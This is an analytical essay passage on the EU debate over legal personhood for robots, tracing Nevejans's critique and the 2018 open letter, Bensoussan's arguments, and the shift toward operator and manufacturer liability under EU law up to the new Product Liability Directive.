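The European Commission never proposed a status for electronic persons and gave almost no public explanation. Most of the arguments against the idea came from outside the Commission, above all from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer who had called robot personality useless and incongruous in her 2016 study for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee.

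### Nevejans's alternative

Nevejans agreed with much of Delvaux's draft. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), the English edition of her study, she accepted that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking and acknowledged that the draft did not depend on robots being conscious. She objected to making a robot liable, but not to Delvaux's aim of ensuring that someone would be.

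She did not think companies were a precedent, because a company, she wrote, is "a mere empty shell" without the human beings who act for it.

She wanted lawmakers to replace the term "robots' liability" with "vicarious liability for the robot", meaning that a person is liable for what the robot does. Who was liable would depend on the cause of the harm. The designer or producer would be liable for a faulty algorithm, and a programmer who wrote an application for an open-source robot would be liable for that application. The user or owner would be liable for harm the robot caused in use or while still learning. If the grocer's delivery robot broke the pedestrian's leg because of behaviour it learned on its rounds, the grocer or the leasing company would pay.

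Nevejans conceded that it may be hard to establish the cause of an accident when a robot learns by itself, and that it would still be difficult to decide who ultimately pays, even under strict liability. But giving the robot legal personhood would not make either question easier. With compulsory insurance, an injured pedestrian is compensated while the insurers argue about the cause, and they would have the same argument if the robot were the defendant.

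Her other objection was symbolic. She wrote that calling a lifeless tool a person would blur the line between the living and the inert, and would probably demote humankind to the rank of a machine. Companies are also lifeless, and calling them persons has not demoted anyone, although they are not built to look and talk like human beings.

### The open letter of 2018

In early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first strategy on artificial intelligence, and Nevejans feared that it might include legal personality for robots. In an appeal for signatures published by the technology trade show SIDO Lyon (2018), she said she had written an open letter to prevent this, modelled on one by Elon Musk.

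The list of signatories kept growing, so published totals differ. Delcker's *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (2018) reported 156 experts from 14 countries on 11 April, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) gives 257 by 8 June, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives 285.

The signatories wanted EU rules for robots but not point (f). They disputed its premise, as they understood it, that nobody could prove who was liable for damage by a self-learning robot. In their view this overestimated even the most advanced robots and owed something to science fiction. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* prints the letter in translation. In it, the signatories consider three existing models of legal status and reject each of them:

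- **The human being.** A robot with this status would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. The signatories thought this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.
- **The company.** A company has human beings behind it to represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
- **The trust.** In this arrangement, which comes from English law, a trustee manages assets for someone else's benefit. The signatories considered it too complex, and it still requires a human being as trustee.

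The argument about human rights is fairly weak. Parliament had not asked for robots to have the status of human beings, and a legislature can grant some rights without granting all of them, as it does with companies. The sociologist James Hughes agreed that the robots of the day should have no rights, but he told Gizmodo Australia that it was circular to argue that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights.

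The argument about companies is much harder to answer, because the representative of Bensoussan's robot person does not direct the robot. Delvaux told Delcker that the robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. That human backing makes the robot more like a company, but it is then unclear why the law should not simply make the human liable.

Supporters of the letter told the press they feared that manufacturers would escape liability, a concern the letter does not mention. Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics who signed the letter, called Parliament's position a "slimy way" for manufacturers to get out of their responsibility. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had no part in the letter, told Gizmodo Australia that the status would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She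 added that her interviewer's cat also makes autonomous decisions but is not held legally responsible.

The worry about incentives is sound. A manufacturer that pays for the accidents its robots cause has a reason to prevent them, and it has less reason if victims can claim only against the robot's own capital. Sharkey's suspicion about motives has less support. Delcker reported that some manufacturers favoured the status, but EUnited Robotics, a European association of robot makers, did not support it. According to The Robot Report, the association expected that humans or companies would be able to answer for every robot on the market in the next 10 to 15 years.

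Some doubts were more practical. The RENFORCE Blog's author signed the letter after a seminar at Utrecht University, having concluded that Parliament should have studied robotics more thoroughly before drafting point (f). At the seminar, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create the status. The EU can harmonise national laws where its internal market needs this, but that would be a difficult basis for an entirely new civil law regime for robots. This was a particular problem for the Commission, which must name a legal basis for every law it proposes.

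Delvaux, the politician most closely associated with electronic persons, responded on 13 April that the experts had read only part of her report. She said she personally preferred the risk-management approach to a legal status for robots, according to Agence Europe. She also told Delcker that Parliament might eventually conclude that full electronic personality "is not a good idea".

### Bensoussan's reply

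Bensoussan, who was still campaigning for electronic personhood, answered the letter in July 2018, in the Planète Robots column that wrongly attributed the proposal to the Commission. He wrote that the new status was in no way meant to make intelligent machines equal to humans, still less to clear manufacturers of responsibility. Citing Delvaux, he said it would simply clarify complicated legislation so that victims could be compensated. He added that robots already outdid people at some tasks, such as playing go and diagnosing certain cancers, and that the law should give them a category that matched their abilities.

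This explains Bensoussan's intent, but the objection was mainly about the status's effects. Whether manufacturers would escape liability depends on the order in which his "cascade" assigns it. He had kept changing that order and did not settle it in his reply.

Bensoussan also quoted the signatories' argument about the human model but not their argument about companies, which mattered more because he had used companies as his precedent for robot personhood. He did not address their claim that people can prove liability even for self-learning robots. His examples of what robots do well are beside the point, because skill at a game such as go does not give a robot money to compensate someone it injures.

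His assurance about equality is also open to doubt. Audit (2024), in *Faut-il conférer la personnalité juridique aux (robots) androïdes ?*, warned that once a humanlike machine is a legal person, its status may gradually take on elements of human personality, even if lawyers resist. Bensoussan's later interest in protecting robots from mistreatment fits that prediction fairly well. Audit thought legal personality for robots was unjustified for now and in the near future, but did not rule it out in the distant future.

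### What the Commission did instead

The Commission's first chance to respond came in the plenary debate of 15 February 2017, where Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, spoke twice. According to the European Parliament's record, he never mentioned electronic persons, even in his closing speech, after several members had attacked the idea. On liability, he said the Commission was consulting on autonomous systems and evaluating the product liability directive. He wanted broader consultation and analysis before drawing conclusions about new laws.

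The Commission's formal response, which Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310, followed in May. According to a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling in the National Law Review, the Commission would continue to evaluate the product liability directive and would consider making people liable for risks they create or are best placed to manage. It rejected Parliament's idea of a European robotics agency and proposed an advisory body instead. The summary does not mention electronic persons, but a summary can leave things out, so this is weaker evidence of the Commission's silence than the record of Moedas's speeches.

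The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018. The strategy promised guidance on the product liability directive and a report on gaps in the liability rules, but did not propose electronic persons. Nevejans's letter may not have been the reason, even though it had become public less than two weeks earlier. The Commission had been concentrating on product liability since at least February 2017, and there is no known evidence that it ever planned to include personhood.

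In November 2019, a group of experts on liability and new technologies appointed by the Commission explicitly rejected legal personality for autonomous systems, concluding that it was unnecessary for the purposes of liability. They reasoned that existing people or companies can generally be held responsible for the risks that lead these systems to cause harm. Where they cannot, the experts thought new laws aimed at those people or companies would work better than creating a new kind of legal person.

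The experts gave the example of a self-driving car that is itself liable for accidents. Someone has to pay for its insurance or provide it with assets. If the money falls short, victims will try to claim from whoever benefits from the car, much as creditors of a company without assets pursue its shareholders. If there is enough money, victims receive what they would have received under ordinary liability and insurance, so the car's legal personality is a formality.

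This argument works even if Bensoussan is right that robots are autonomous. He could still reply that the law should recognise who really acted. The experts considered only liability and did not address that point.

The group also recommended strict liability for operators of some risky technologies used in public places. Its conclusions did not bind the Commission, so its rejection of personhood was not a formal refusal by the Commission. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to practical concerns about accountability and feasibility rather than philosophical objections. This explanation describes the experts' reasoning well, but Nevejans and her fellow signatories also objected to treating machines as persons at all.

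### Parliament changes its mind

On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted a resolution on liability for AI, drafted by Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP. Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It argued that where nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, the people who create, maintain or control the risk can be liable. In the annex, it recommended that any changes to the law start by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

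The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, Parliament rejected personhood, which it had never demanded but had voted in 2017 to keep as an option. It instead wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI.

### Bensoussan's verdict in 2021

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Two months later Bensoussan told Rozenfeld that the proposal was "entirely relevant" but incomplete. He liked having common rules for all AI rather than separate laws for cars, ships and drones, and thought regulating by risk was the only possible approach. But he compared the proposal to the rules for putting medicines on the market and called it short-term law that would eventually have to be replaced by proper rules on liability, dignity and who makes the final decision.

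Bensoussan was right that the proposal left out compensation for victims, which the Commission was handling separately. He would have preferred a charter of general principles, closer to what he said Parliament had proposed. When he predicted that robots would have an equivalent of legal personality within ten years, he did not mention that Parliament had rejected the idea eight months earlier.

Bensoussan found support for his theory in a French ordinance of 14 April 2021 on cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. While the automated system is in control, responsibility can pass from the driver to the manufacturer. He called this an implicit recognition of robot personality. He reasoned that if a driver can delegate the driving, the car must be autonomous and therefore ought to be responsible. In his view, the car is what acts, and the manufacturer is responsible only because the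 law makes it so.

The conclusion does not follow, because people delegate work to lifts and autopilots without treating them as persons, and the law often makes one party answer for what another does, as when employers answer for their employees. When the French government decided who should answer for a self-driving car, it chose the manufacturer. The ordinance also concerns criminal liability, although Bensoussan described it as an interim way of compensating victims. French law had required motor insurers to compensate injured pedestrians since 1985.

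In the same interview he praised a Nevada law as common sense because, by his account, it made whoever puts a self-driving car on the road responsible. This praise is hard to reconcile with his view that making the manufacturer responsible is arbitrary.

### The delivery robot under the new rules

More than five of Bensoussan's ten years have passed, and EU law has moved further away from robot personality. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the people and companies that supply or use AI systems. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused their injury. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it did so later that year.

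A new Product Liability Directive did become law in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive treats software as a product. If the grocer's delivery robot goes on the market in 2027 and learns to cut corners on its rounds, a court deciding whether it is defective must take into account its ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. These rules close much of the gap that Parliament described in 2017.

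The pedestrian still has the burden of proof, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If she wins, she can claim the full 40,000 euros from the manufacturer, however little capital the robot might have had under Bensoussan's scheme.

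If the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, it was not defective, and she would have to rely on national law. In France, the keeper of a thing is liable without fault for the damage it causes, so the grocer or the leasing company would probably have to pay. In a country that requires proof of fault, she might get nothing. Bensoussan's compulsory insurance for robots would cover that case, but so would strict liability and compulsory insurance for the grocer.
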